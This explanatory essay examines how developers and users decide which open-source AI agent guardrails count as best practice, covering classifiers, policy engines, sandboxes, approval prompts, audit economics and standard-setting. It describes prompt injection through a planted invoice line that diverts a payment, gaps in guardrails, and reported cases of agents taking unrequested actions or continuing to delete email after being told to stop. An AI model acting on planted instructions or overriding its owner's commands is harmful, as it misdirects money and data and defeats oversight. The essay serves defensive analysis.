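# How Communities Decide Which Open-Source AI Agent Guardrails Are Best Practice

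## What is an open-source guardrail for an AI agent, and when is it best practice?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions such as sending mail, running code or paying bills. A guardrail is a component outside the agent's main model that checks, limits or blocks what goes into the model, what comes out of it, or what the agent does. Companies, universities and volunteers publish open-source guardrails, whose code anyone may read, change and reuse. Installing one takes little effort, but judging whether it works takes much more, so many people rely on what developers, researchers and foundations treat as "best practice", a phrase with at least three different meanings. Guardrails also differ widely in what they can stop.

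### From a request to a payment

Suppose a personal assistant can read its owner's email, send replies and make payments, and the owner asks it to pay the plumber's invoice that came this morning. The language model inside the assistant only produces text, and an ordinary program around it turns some of that text into action. The model first writes a tool call, a short structured line that names a tool and its inputs, in this case to search the inbox. The program runs the search and adds the plumber's email to the text the model is working from. The model then writes a second tool call with a payee, an account number and an amount, which the program passes to the bank. Finally, the model writes the owner a note confirming the payment.

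Many agents make such calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. The agent's host program asks each tool server for a list of its tools and then calls them by name, and a proxy between the host and the server can examine every call before forwarding it (Yan, 2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*). No central authority verifies that a tool's name and description match what the tool does.

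A guardrail can therefore act on the owner's request, on the email before the model processes it, on the payment call before the program executes it, on the environment in which the tools run, or on the assistant's outgoing reply. The placement matters because a filter on the owner's request does not check the plumber's email, and a check on the payment call covers the payee and amount, but usually not the reason for the payment.

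Attacks can enter an agent at different places. In a jailbreak, users themselves try to make the model do what its rules forbid, such as writing threats to a neighbour. In a prompt injection, someone else plants text in material the agent reads, to redirect it against its user's wishes. For example, an invoice might carry a line telling the assistant to pay a different account, and the owner may never notice it. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Open-Sources RAMPART and Clarity to Secure AI Agents During Development* (2026) gives emails, files and web pages as typical carriers. Prompt injection can work because the program adds this material to the model's working text in the same form as the owner's instruction, and the model has no dependable way to tell them apart. A chatbot may then give a bad answer, but an agent may go on to call tools, access files or take actions in a browser, as *A Large-Scale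 Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) points out.

Mondaq's *Every AI Agent In Your Enterprise Needs A Human* reports how often each occurred in Microsoft's 90-day count of attacks on AI workloads in its Azure cloud. Jailbreaks and other attempts to bypass safety rules made up 16% of the observed activity, and malicious links that arrived through model and tool outputs made up 52%. These figures come from company systems, and home assistants may well face a different mix, but a guardrail built only against misbehaving users would have missed most of what Microsoft recorded.

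An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop. Her instruction was just more text for the model to process, and no separate component enforced it, which is the reason to put a guardrail outside the main model.

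### Four kinds of guardrail

The most familiar kind of guardrail is a classifier model, such as Meta's Llama Guard or Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. A classifier is a second, usually smaller model that labels text, for example as "safe" or "unsafe", and often gives a category of harm. It could block the owner's request for threats, or block the threats in the assistant's output. Unlike a list of banned phrases, a classifier can handle wording that nobody foresaw.

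A guardrail model can recognise only the harms its developers trained it to recognise. Mozilla.ai, which publishes a common interface for trying out different guardrails, explains in *Introducing any-guardrail* that a single model usually covers a subset of harms, and that companies often complain of poor results in their own setting because the model's categories do not fit or their texts differ from its training data. The polite sentence about a changed account number in the plumber's invoice, for example, contains no hatred or violence, so a classifier trained on harmful content is unlikely to flag it.

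Most of these classifiers are open-weight, which is weaker than open source. Anyone may download the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its verdicts, but the training data may stay secret. Nobody can tell what the verdicts will be by reading the parameters, so an outsider has to run the model on examples and count the errors. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guardrail models this way on 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese. On a scale to 100 that penalises both missed harms and false alarms, Llama Guard 4 scored 66.5 on prompts and the largest Qwen3Guard scored 88.4. Llama Guard 4's older and smaller predecessor, Llama Guard 3, scored 73.1. *TRACE* also had the models quote the words that justified each verdict. The best model scored below 15 out of 100 on this task, so a classifier's own explanation is a poor substitute for testing.

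Three large language models supplied most of the correct answers behind these scores by majority vote, and one belongs to the Qwen family, which may have slightly favoured Qwen3Guard. The benchmark covers harmful prompts, reasoning and responses but no tool calls, so a score of 88 is very little evidence that a guardrail would catch a misdirected payment.

A newer type of classifier takes a written policy together with the text and judges whether the text complies, so anyone can read the rules it is meant to apply. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) lists among open-weight safety models, works this way. Tests are still needed to check whether the model applies the policy faithfully.

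With a rule or policy engine, a person writes down in advance what the agent may do, and a program enforces it. NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit from 2023, lets developers add "programmable rails" to applications built on language models. Microsoft released its Agent Governance Toolkit on 2 April 2026 under the permissive MIT licence. According to Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026), its policy engine intercepts every action before execution and checks it against rules written in a readable format (YAML, Rego or Cedar). The check takes less than a tenth of a millisecond. Six other packages cover functions such as agent identity, emergency shutdown, plug-in signing and compliance records. The owner of a single assistant could do without most of them.

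For the plumber's invoice, one rule might forbid payments above 200 euros, and another might forbid payments to any account the owner has not approved. The second rule would block the diverted payment however persuasive the planted text was, because the engine compares only the account numbers. It always reaches the same decision for the same action under the same rules.

Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, an undated page that accompanies the code, states that the toolkit does not detect indirect prompt injection that corrupts an agent's reasoning. It also does not check whether actions that are harmless individually are harmful together. For example, if the rules allow an agent both to read a customer database and to post to a chat channel, the agent can post the customer list to a public channel without breaking a rule. Similarly, the assistant could include someone's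 private correspondence in a reply to an approved address.

According to the page, if a developer installs the toolkit but forgets to load any rules, the engine allows everything, even though the dashboard displays the status "governed". A strict mode blocks anything that no rule permits, but the developer has to turn it on. Microsoft recommends using the toolkit as one of several layers, with a content filter such as Llama Guard above it and containers and network restrictions below.

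Openness helps an outsider far more here than it does with a classifier, because a reader can take a rule and a proposed payment and work out the result on paper. A reader can also see the dangerous default. Microsoft credits three of the listed gaps to outside analyses. One of these analyses, a red-team review (an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses) by a firm called Periculo, raised the problem of the missing rules. Reading the rules shows what each one does, but not whether the owner has thought of the right ones.

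Isolation and permission limits restrict the damage an agent can do if it goes wrong. A sandbox is a closed-off environment in which a program can run without reaching the rest of the computer. A permission limit gives the agent only some of its owner's powers, such as access to one mail folder or a payment card with 300 euros on it. These limits hold regardless of what text the model has processed, so the agent can't spend more than the 300 euros on the card.

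Several such projects have moved to foundations in recent months. In October, Vaughan-Nichols reported in *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four New Open Agent Projects* (2026) that the foundation had taken in OpenSandbox, a tool for sandboxed execution. In November, Nvidia gave the Cloud Native Computing Foundation OpenShell, which enforces fixed limits on agents' use of tools and services (iXBT, *Nvidia передала независимому фонду систему защиты автономных ИИ-агентов*, 2026). More than 100 organisations use OpenShell.

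The weakness is in the permissions the job itself requires. An assistant that pays bills needs permission to send money, and it can use that same permission to pay a fraudulent invoice. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions when they stray* (2026), which covers a commercial product that grants an agent only the authority its current task needs, points out that an agent with entirely appropriate access can still come across a malicious instruction in a document.

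A limit can also cover one way of doing something and miss another. Dai and colleagues found that 152 of the 157 open-source agent projects they examined gave agents several ways to do similar things. For example, a spending cap on an assistant's payment tool doesn't stop the assistant from spending through a browser in which the owner has logged in to the bank. Outsiders can usefully review a sandbox's code and default settings, but the protection depends on the settings on the user's own machine.

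Human confirmation is the simplest of the four. Before sending a payment, the assistant shows the owner the payee and the amount and waits for approval. This can catch errors that no rule anticipated, because the owner has information the software lacks, such as that the plumber has banked at the same branch for years.

Approval prompts work only if people read them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review played a role in 105. In 80 of those, the agent's actions were approved automatically, in some cases because the user had switched the prompts off to avoid answering hundreds in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect, so even a careful reader could not have judged it. Paying attention to the prompt may not be enough either. In an experiment with 303 people, *Are You Sure?* (2026)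 found widespread susceptibility to deception passed on by an agent, and it recommends warnings that interrupt the user and make checking easy.

One remedy is to ask for approval less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure of 84% fewer prompts in its coding agent, Claude Code, once actions inside a sandbox no longer needed approval. The user's safety then depends on the sandbox being configured correctly. Anyone can read a guardrail's open-source code to see when a prompt appears and what it displays, but only a study of people can show how they respond to it.

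### Three meanings of best practice

When someone calls a guardrail best practice, they may mean that a consensus document recommends it. In June 2026, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit whose security lists many developers follow, published a paper on agent security with a maturity scale from 0 to 3. Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Introduces Agentic AI Security Maturity Framework* (2026) reports that level 2 makes human involvement in high-impact decisions mandatory. Such a recommendation records what a group of informed people agreed on, whether they relied on good test results or mostly on experience and analogy.

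Others may use "best practice" to mean what most projects do by default. Dai and colleagues come closest to measuring this. Their 157 projects each had at least 100 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. At least 143 contained some form of approval control, and at least 107 some form of sandboxing, but only 8 contained tests specifically for prompt injection, jailbreaks or similar attacks. So the controls are much more common than tests of whether they withstand attack. The researchers recorded whether a mechanism existed in the code, so a sandbox that ships switched off would count. A count of controls that are on by default would probably be lower.

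The third meaning of "best practice" is that a guardrail has performed best in tests. Which guardrail wins depends on what the testers chose to measure. Among the classifiers that Wu and colleagues compared, PolyGuard came first on prompts and YuFeng-XGuard came first on final responses, but neither result applies to payments.

Human confirmation shows how much the meanings can differ. It meets the first because OWASP's paper calls for it, and on Dai and colleagues' evidence it nearly meets the second. Yan tested it with 113 people who had no professional background in software. They all supervised the same simulated day, in which an agent attempted 18 actions involving things like email, purchases and personal data. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's request. One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, a model reviewed the actions automatically. The third group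 set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence (spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and access to private information).

The third group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules. This amounted to human confirmation for the actions that matter most, which is close to what OWASP describes. Its members faced about 11 prompts instead of 18, but they had the worst protection of the three groups. Yan's counts imply that about 60% of all unrequested actions succeeded under their standing rules, compared with roughly 46% under automatic review and 40% when people approved every action separately. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through in the third group.

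One trial with scripted actions and no real money does not refute the recommendation. The three designs differed in several ways, so the gap between them cannot be attributed to any one feature, and OWASP writes for organisations with trained staff. The agent also initiated the unrequested actions itself, and people might respond differently to an injected payment. Still, the best design in the trial let through about two in five unrequested actions. The documents do recommend confirmation prompts and the code does include them, but an owner who hears that they are best practice could easily expect much more protection than they provide.

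Microsoft's toolkit has a similar gap between what is claimed and what has been tested. Microsoft calls it the first toolkit to address all ten risks on OWASP's list for agents, but Microsoft itself mapped the risks to the toolkit's features. For goal hijacking, the risk closest to prompt injection, Microsoft lists a classifier of the agent's intent in its announcement. Yet according to the toolkit's limitations page, it does not detect indirect prompt injection. The two statements are consistent only if "addressing" a risk means less than stopping it. Microsoft also counts more than 9,500 automated tests. These are evidence of careful engineering, but an owner worried about a diverted payment would need evidence from people who had tried to divert one.

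Evidence of that kind reaches users, if at all, through several steps. A community recommends a guardrail, benchmarks and other tests measure it, red teams try to break it, and signals such as stars, download counts and badges convey the results to people who will never read the code. Any of these steps can fail even when the others work. A community can recommend a guardrail before anyone tests it, a test can measure the wrong threat, and a red team's result can go unread. A signal can also remain after the protection is gone, as it does when a dashboard reports "governed" with no rules loaded.

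## Why do casual users rely on the community instead of auditing the code?

The owner of the bill-paying assistant could ignore the community's verdict and inspect the guardrail personally, since the code is open. Whether that is worth the effort depends on the chance p that the guardrail has a serious defect, the loss L that the defect would cause this user, and the chance q that the audit finds the defect if there is one. An audit pays for one user only if

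q × p × L > the cost of the audit.

The left-hand side is the loss the user can expect to avoid. It assumes that a user who learns of the defect avoids the whole loss, for example by switching to another guardrail, so if anything it overstates the benefit.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the chance that a defect causes a loss (p) is 2% and the loss (L) is $5,000. A novice who reads the code might have a 10% chance of spotting the defect, which makes the audit worth 0.10 × 0.02 × $5,000 = $10. Even an audit certain to find the defect would be worth only $100, and reading unfamiliar code properly takes days.

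Now suppose a security firm charges $50,000 for an audit that finds 70% of serious defects. The audit is worth $70 to one user, but if 10,000 people use the same guardrail and all act on the result, it is worth $700,000, or 14 times its cost. If each paid $5, they would cover the bill. But they face what economists call the free-rider problem. No single user would pay for the audit, and because published results are free to read, each has a reason to wait for someone else to pay.

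A company that could lose $5 million would get $70,000 of expected benefit from the same audit, so it might pay for one on its own. Casual users benefit only if the company publishes the findings, and its auditors will concentrate on the company's own settings and threats, which may be quite different from those of a home user's assistant.

The benefit also depends on how many users learn of the defect and act on it. In the example, the audit breaks even if 715 users do. If only 500 of the 10,000 do, the audit saves an expected $35,000 but costs $50,000. The next release may introduce new defects, so auditors have to repeat part of the work.

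A user could instead have an AI model review the code for about $2, and the review would pay for itself if it found more than 2% of serious defects. But the user can't tell whether the model finds 2% of them or 60%, so they would still be relying on a product of unknown quality.

### Why using a guardrail doesn't reveal its quality

Buyers who can't inspect a product in advance can often judge it by using it, as they do with a restaurant or a mattress. In 1973 the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni used the term "credence goods" for products whose quality buyers can't judge even after use. Car repair is a common example, because a driver who pays for a new part often can't tell whether the old one was faulty.

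Protection against attacks is largely a credence good, meaning that users can't easily judge its quality even after using it. Suppose that one user in fifty encounters an attack in a given year. The other 49 would have a year without incident even if their guardrail blocked nothing, so they would have no more reason to complain than the users of a guardrail that works. A log of blocked actions doesn't show which attacks the guardrail missed. A user whose payment is diverted learns that the guardrail failed once, but not how often it fails.

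Users can judge how long a guardrail takes to install, whether it slows the agent down and how often it interrupts them. Their recommendations to each other will therefore mostly reflect convenience, and they may widely recommend a guardrail that flags almost nothing. This limits how much the community can learn from a large number of satisfied users. Even many years of use without incident are weak evidence of protection unless someone knows how many attacks there were, so deliberate tests matter much more for guardrails than for, say, a text editor.

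### When is it rational to take someone's word?

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) argued that a person can have good reasons to believe a claim simply because they have good reasons to believe that someone else has good reasons to believe it. For example, an assistant's owner might have good reasons to believe that a guardrail blocks diverted payments because they have good reasons to trust the judgment of a security researcher who has tested it.

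Hardwig holds that a person can rationally believe something on an expert's word even if they have not made the inquiry themselves, could not make it, cannot assess the expert's evidence and perhaps would not understand it. Otherwise, he argues, most beliefs in a complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their culture learned more. Experts depend on each other in the same way. One of his examples is a physics article with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it.

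For this argument to support trusting a guardrail, the chain of trust has to end with someone who has evidence about the guardrail itself. B's reasons are evidence only about A's competence, and the case for the guardrail gets no stronger when B hears that A vouches for it. Without someone who has that evidence, an owner could install a guardrail because a blogger recommends it, the blogger could recommend it because a foundation lists it, and the foundation could list it because so many people have installed it, even though none of them has tested it.

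Hardwig also accepts refusing to defer to an expert who may have a stake in the answer, be lying, or be covering for colleagues. He thinks these suspicions should weigh more with laypeople than with other experts, because an expert can check a biased colleague's argument on its merits. An engineer who doubts a vendor's test can try to rerun it, while the assistant's owner can only ask who ran it and who paid for it. If the experts disagree and the owner can't tell which is better, Hardwig advises suspending judgement, or else admitting that the choice has no rational basis.

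Some philosophers object that this leaves the layperson's trust blind, since someone who can't assess the evidence will also struggle to identify the experts. Hardwig concedes much of this, saying that a layperson can expose only the more obvious frauds and that asking a second expert about the first only extends the layperson's dependence on experts. I think the objection is less damaging for guardrails than for physics, because some useful checks need no expertise.

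An owner can see whether the tester sells the product, whether a second group got similar results, and whether the report states how many attacks succeeded.

A casual user can reasonably rely on the community if someone has checked the guardrail, the checkers are competent and independent of its makers, their verdict is public, and the user can recognise it. The first two conditions come from Hardwig's argument. The other two follow from the audit example, in which a result that reached only 500 people wasn't worth its price. Recognising a verdict can be difficult because people can manipulate star counts and publish malicious add-ons that look like ordinary ones.

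### Does anyone check?

People often assume that many others have read the code of open-source software. They usually justify this with a line from Eric Raymond's 1997 essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." The free-rider problem is a reason to doubt the assumption. If reading code takes a lot of work and each user can wait for others to do it, a project may have millions of users and very few people who read its code.

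This is roughly what happened with OpenSSL, an open-source library that much of the web used to encrypt its traffic. In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw that let outsiders read fragments of a server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. The flaw had been in released versions for about two years. Some of the world's richest companies depended on OpenSSL, but it had only one full-time developer. After the disclosure, the Linux Foundation and a group of technology companies set up a fund for neglected projects like it. These companies had a great deal to lose even before the disclosure, and by the formula, an audit would have been worth the cost for many of them individually.

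The backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found in most Linux systems, raises doubts about the second premise as well. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to the project for more than two years, became a co-maintainer, and in early 2024 hid a backdoor in two releases. The attacker had become one of the people users trusted to check the code. Part of the malicious code was only in the packaged releases, so even a careful reader of the public repository would not have seen all of it. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor in March 2024 after noticing that remote logins took about half a second longer than they should. Most stable Linux versions had not yet adopted the affected releases.

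Defenders of open source can fairly reply that Raymond's fuller claim is about projects with many testers and co-developers, and that OpenSSL had hardly any. Outsiders found both problems, and open code made it easier for them to trace the cause. Closed products also have flaws that survive for years, and outsiders are less likely to find them. Two famous failures are also too few to tell how often open-source review fails.

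Still, the reply is only that people can check open code, while the casual user needs to know that they did. Freund was looking into performance, not security, when he found the backdoor. Dai and colleagues found that even fairly popular agent projects rarely contain tests for attacks.

### What developers and users do in practice

Professional developers could read a package's code before installing it, but they also consider what other people think of it. For *Selecting Third-Party Libraries* (2020), Larios Vargas and colleagues interviewed 16 developers and surveyed 115. They identified 26 factors that influence which library developers choose, including its popularity and how active its community is.

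People who use agents face a smaller version of the audit problem every time the agent asks for permission. They only have to inspect one action, but that can still be demanding. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a short, routine-looking request to run a setup script, where approving the request means approving everything in the script.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners how they handle permission requests. Of the 107 who answered the permission questions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests."

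In the same survey, 76.6% of practitioners said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 57.0% said they were more likely to grant a permission if they trusted the tool or its vendor, whether from experience or by reputation. Most (58.9%) said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, which is access that a bill-paying assistant needs. These answers are self-reported, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that the true share who have grown careless is higher.

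Usage records also support this. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, and that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses the prompts. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier approval rate of 93%. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give the agent more freedom.

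Most requests are probably harmless, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users also rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, so they evidently push back when a decision seems worth their attention. To see how users handle harmful requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

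Anthropic published these results to support a change in its own product, which now uses the classifier by default on several plans. The testers also worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone whose files or money were at risk. The exact rates may not carry over to ordinary use. The decline over a session is more persuasive because it fits what other researchers have found about repeated security warnings.

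All this evidence comes from people who write or test software for a living. The participants in Yan's trial were closer to the casual user, and they too approved many actions they hadn't requested. Setting standing rules didn't reliably save them time once Yan counted the time spent setting them.

Casual users rely on the community when they choose a guardrail. They also rely on whoever chose its default settings, because they are unlikely to examine each action closely enough to make up for a bad default.

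### A user who built his own setup

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, took the opposite approach. A post on his website, *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (2026), describes how he keeps his data away from outside companies where possible. He runs an open-weight model, Qwen3.5, on a laptop with a high-end graphics processor. He mostly uses the model in a sandbox, where programs can see only one folder and any other files he has explicitly allowed.

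Buterin also wrote a small program that controls the agent's access to his email and Signal accounts. The agent can read messages and send messages to him, but he must manually confirm any message to someone else. For cryptocurrency wallets, he suggests letting the agent spend up to $100 a day without confirmation. Both rules limit what an attacker could do with a successful prompt injection.

The audit formula helps explain why this makes sense for him but not for most people. Someone with large cryptocurrency holdings has a high L, and an experienced programmer has a higher q and needs less time. The owner of the bill-paying assistant has $5,000 at risk, so the laptop alone could cost more than an audit would ever save.

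Even so, Buterin depends on others at almost every level. He did not write the operating system, the sandboxing tool or the agent software, and he thanks eight people by name for help and advice. He lists hidden backdoors in language models among his concerns, and he can't rule one out in the open-weight model he runs. When a programming task was too hard for the local model, he sent it to Claude.

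Buterin's post gives an example of community advice that a user can check. He had been running his model with a program called ollama until people on Twitter told him that llama-server was better. He tried both and found that only llama-server could fit the model onto his graphics processor. A test like that takes minutes and gives a clear answer. Finding out whether one sandbox is more secure than another would have taken him longer, and he begins the post by warning readers not to copy his tools and assume that they are secure.

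Buterin's main safeguard is to require both a human and the model to approve risky actions. He hopes the two will fail in different ways, so that one catches what the other misses. Anthropic's experiment offers a rough test. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the human testers stopped only 6 of those. Adding the human would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%. Buterin's approval prompts concern messages to real people and sizeable payments from his own wallet. They presumably appear much less often than a coding agent's, so he may well pay closer attention than the testers did. A casual user who leaves an agent to ask about everything doesn't have this advantage.

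## How does a community settle on a guardrail standard?

Communities usually agree on a technical standard in stages. People draw up a shared list of risks, publish a draft for comment, write a reference implementation (working code that shows how to carry out the recommendation), agree on a common interface, make the result a default in popular software, and revise it when problems appear. The order varies, and many efforts stop partway. Different people have the final say at different stages, so a guardrail can gain a lot of support without anyone having tried to break it.

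### From a list of risks to a default setting

In December 2025, OWASP published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a shared list of risks for AI agents. The list developed from a catalogue of 15 threats that an OWASP working group published that February. More than 100 people contributed, including researchers, practitioners and staff of companies that sell security products. A review board then examined the list, with experts from bodies such as the US standards agency NIST and Britain's Alan Turing Institute. The ten entries include goal hijacking, misuse of tools, poisoned memory and the exploitation of people's trust in agents.

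In 2023, about 125 active contributors to OWASP's earlier list for language models wrote up 43 possible threats in a month, then cut them to ten in several rounds of voting. Voting is a reasonable way to rank threats, because the ranking depends partly on priorities. It can't establish how well a particular guardrail stops any of them, and OWASP doesn't use it for that. The organisation has a policy against endorsing commercial products, and its agentic list names risks and general countermeasures without approving any tool. The owner of the bill-paying assistant could learn from that list that planted text might redirect a payment, but not which guardrail to install.

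A draft recommendation then needs criticism from people who didn't write it. The Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry coalition that NVIDIA launched in July 2026, has opened its proposal for sharing reports of AI incidents to such criticism. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and other members wrote the draft, and anyone can raise an issue or submit a change on GitHub.

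The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's protocols, has the best-known rule for deciding when a discussion is over. The chair of a working group judges whether the group has reached "rough consensus", rather than holding a vote. Under guidance the IETF published in 2014, this means that the group has addressed every objection, though not necessarily accepted it. Five people with an unanswered technical objection can therefore hold up a proposal that a hundred support, and a proposal with only five supporters can go ahead if the group has already answered the objection of the hundred people against it. Anyone who thinks the chair judged wrongly can appeal. The rule gives a company less reason to send many of its own staff, but it favours people who can keep up with a long technical discussion, which few casual users can do.

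Working code exposes problems that readers of a draft miss. For its highest grade of standard, the IETF asks for at least two independent implementations that work together, because two teams may read the same sentence differently. In agent security, for example, SPIFFE defines open standards for giving software services cryptographic identities, and SPIRE implements them, as Campus Technology's *Tech Industry Leaders Launch Open Secure AI Alliance* explains. Engineers can settle some disagreements by running the code, and the project's maintainers settle the rest when they decide which changes to accept. Critics who lose can copy the code and develop their own version, known as a fork, but they then have to persuade users to adopt it.

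Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST), a non-profit that started in February 2025, works mostly on code. It began with more than $27 million from backers that included OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox. Its projects include Osprey, a rule engine that originated at Discord, and Coop, a console for people who review flagged material. ROOST also worked with OpenAI on the release of gpt-oss-safeguard, the classifier that takes a written policy, and it runs a community where developers share their experience with such models. ROOST gives small organisations tools they could not have built themselves. But it focuses mainly on harmful material on online platforms, and a tool's success there would be weak evidence that it can stop a diverted payment.

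Open contribution also creates a validation problem. In an interview for IT Brew's *What the latest alliance for open source AI means for cybersecurity*, Frank Dickson of the research firm IDC asks how anyone validates code from people who "are doing things for free". He expects more projects to sign their code cryptographically. A signature can show that nobody has altered a guardrail since its developer signed it, but the guardrail may still miss most attacks.

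With a common interface, an agent can consult any guardrail in the same way. For example, it might send a proposed payment in an agreed format and receive "allow", "block" or "ask the owner" in return. Owners could replace a poor guardrail without rebuilding the agent, and testers could run several guardrails through the same trial. Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail offers something like this for classifiers. The Autonomous Action Runtime Management specification is another candidate. Security MEA's *CSAI Foundation Advances Efforts to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* reports that the CSAI Foundation, connected with the Cloud Security Alliance, acquired the specification through the generosity of Vanta, a corporate member of the Alliance.

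No guardrail interface is yet nearly as widely used as MCP, the protocol that connects agents to tools. When interfaces compete, the most widely used one usually becomes the standard, because each developer gains by choosing what others already use. Developers can agree quickly this way, but they may settle on an interface only because it came first.

Defaults matter most for casual users, because many of them will never change a setting. The maintainers of an agent framework, or the company that owns it, can choose the defaults without a vote. They have a reason to choose permissive settings, because they will hear from users whose work the guardrail interrupts but seldom from users whom a stricter default would have protected. The Alliance could have some influence on defaults. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* lists its members, including OpenClaw, LangChain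 and OpenHands, whose software many people use to build or run agents. If those three switched on the same protection by default, it would reach far more people than another guidance document.

Communities reopen all of these decisions when they revise a standard. OWASP issued a new edition of its list of language-model risks in November 2024, little more than a year after the first, and added entries such as applications leaking their hidden instructions. A list is fairly easy to update, but defaults are harder to change once people have built software around them.

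### How cryptographers agreed on a cipher

The clearest example of a community converging on one security tool is the competition that produced the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). A cipher scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the 1990s the US government's standard cipher was DES, whose 56-bit key had about 7 × 10¹⁶ possible values. That was too few by July 1998, when the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

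NIST announced in January 1997 that it would seek a replacement. It asked the public to comment on the requirements and issued a formal call for entries in September. Entries had to encrypt data in 128-bit blocks and accept keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits. Entrants had to supply working code and agree that anyone could use the winning design without paying royalties. NIST received 21 submissions by the deadline in June 1998 and accepted 15 as complete.

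It then invited everyone to attack them. At the first conference, in August 1998, six cryptographers presented a weakness in MAGENTA, Deutsche Telekom's entry. Four of the six had helped design rival ciphers. The competition gave experts a strong motive to look for faults in each other's work, and because they had to publish their attacks, everyone else could check whether the faults were real.

In August 1999, NIST narrowed the candidates to MARS, RC6, Rijndael, Serpent and Twofish. More attacks and speed tests followed. At the third conference, in April 2000, NIST used feedback forms to collect opinions on the five. Rijndael received 86 positive and 10 negative opinions, Serpent 59 and 7, and MARS 13 and 84. These opinions did not bind NIST. On 2 October 2000 it chose Rijndael, designed by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and published a detailed report on its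 reasons. Rijndael became the official standard in November 2001.

Even NIST's choice of Rijndael over Serpent required judgement. Ciphers scramble data in repeated rounds, and researchers estimate the safety margin by attacking versions with fewer rounds. By 2000 they had attacks on 7 of the 10 rounds that Rijndael uses with 128-bit keys, but on only about 9 of Serpent's 32. Serpent appeared to have the larger safety margin, but Rijndael was faster in most settings. NIST explained publicly that it considered all five finalists secure enough and gave weight to speed and ease of implementation, so people who preferred Serpent could read why it wasn't chosen.

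### Why a guardrail is harder to judge than a cipher

The contestants in the AES competition agreed that a cipher was broken if an attacker who could choose messages and see them encrypted had a way to recover a 128-bit key much faster than by trying all 2¹²⁸ possibilities. A machine that tried 10¹⁸ keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. If someone publishes a faster method, others can count its steps. By 2011, the best attack researchers had found on the full 128-bit version needed about 2¹²⁶ steps, which makes no practical difference.

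A guardrail has no single goal of this kind. Whether a payment of 400 euros to a new account is harmful depends on what the owner wanted, and two owners may want different things. A guardrail also has two ways to fail, because it can let an attack through or block something harmless. The expected yearly cost to one user is roughly

attacks × share missed × loss per attack + harmless actions × false positive rate × cost per interruption.

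Suppose an assistant faces 2 attacks and carries out 1,000 harmless actions in a year, and each needless interruption costs its owner $5 in time. Guardrail A misses 5% of attacks and blocks 5% of harmless actions. Guardrail B misses 20% of attacks but blocks only 0.5% of harmless actions. If a successful attack costs $5,000, A costs the owner $750 a year and B costs $2,025. If a successful attack costs only $100, A costs $260 and B costs $65. The same test results therefore favor A for the first owner and B for the second, so contest organizers would need to specify the assistant's job and the potential losses before declaring a winner.

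Guardrails and the agents they protect also keep changing. Cryptographers have been attacking the same AES design for more than 25 years, and every failed attempt adds to the evidence that it is secure. By contrast, a guardrail's developer may release a new version every month, the agent's main model may change, and the owner may connect a new tool. Each change makes earlier test results less informative. Attackers also change their methods and can target whatever the community has just adopted.

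Still, parts of a guardrail can have a goal almost as exact as a cipher's. One counterexample is enough to refute a claim about a policy engine such as "the program never sends money to an account that is not on the approved list", or a claim about a sandbox such as "code in this sandbox can't read files outside this folder". A public competition to disprove such claims could work much as the AES competition did. It would work less well for a classifier that has to recognise manipulation in ordinary prose, or for a confirmation prompt, whose success depends on whether a tired person reads it.

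A community can also agree on a testing method and let each organisation supply its own policy. Red Hat takes this approach with asago, an open-source project it announced in August 2026 with ten partners, including Microsoft, NVIDIA, IBM Research, the browser company Brave, the Alan Turing Institute and North Carolina State University.

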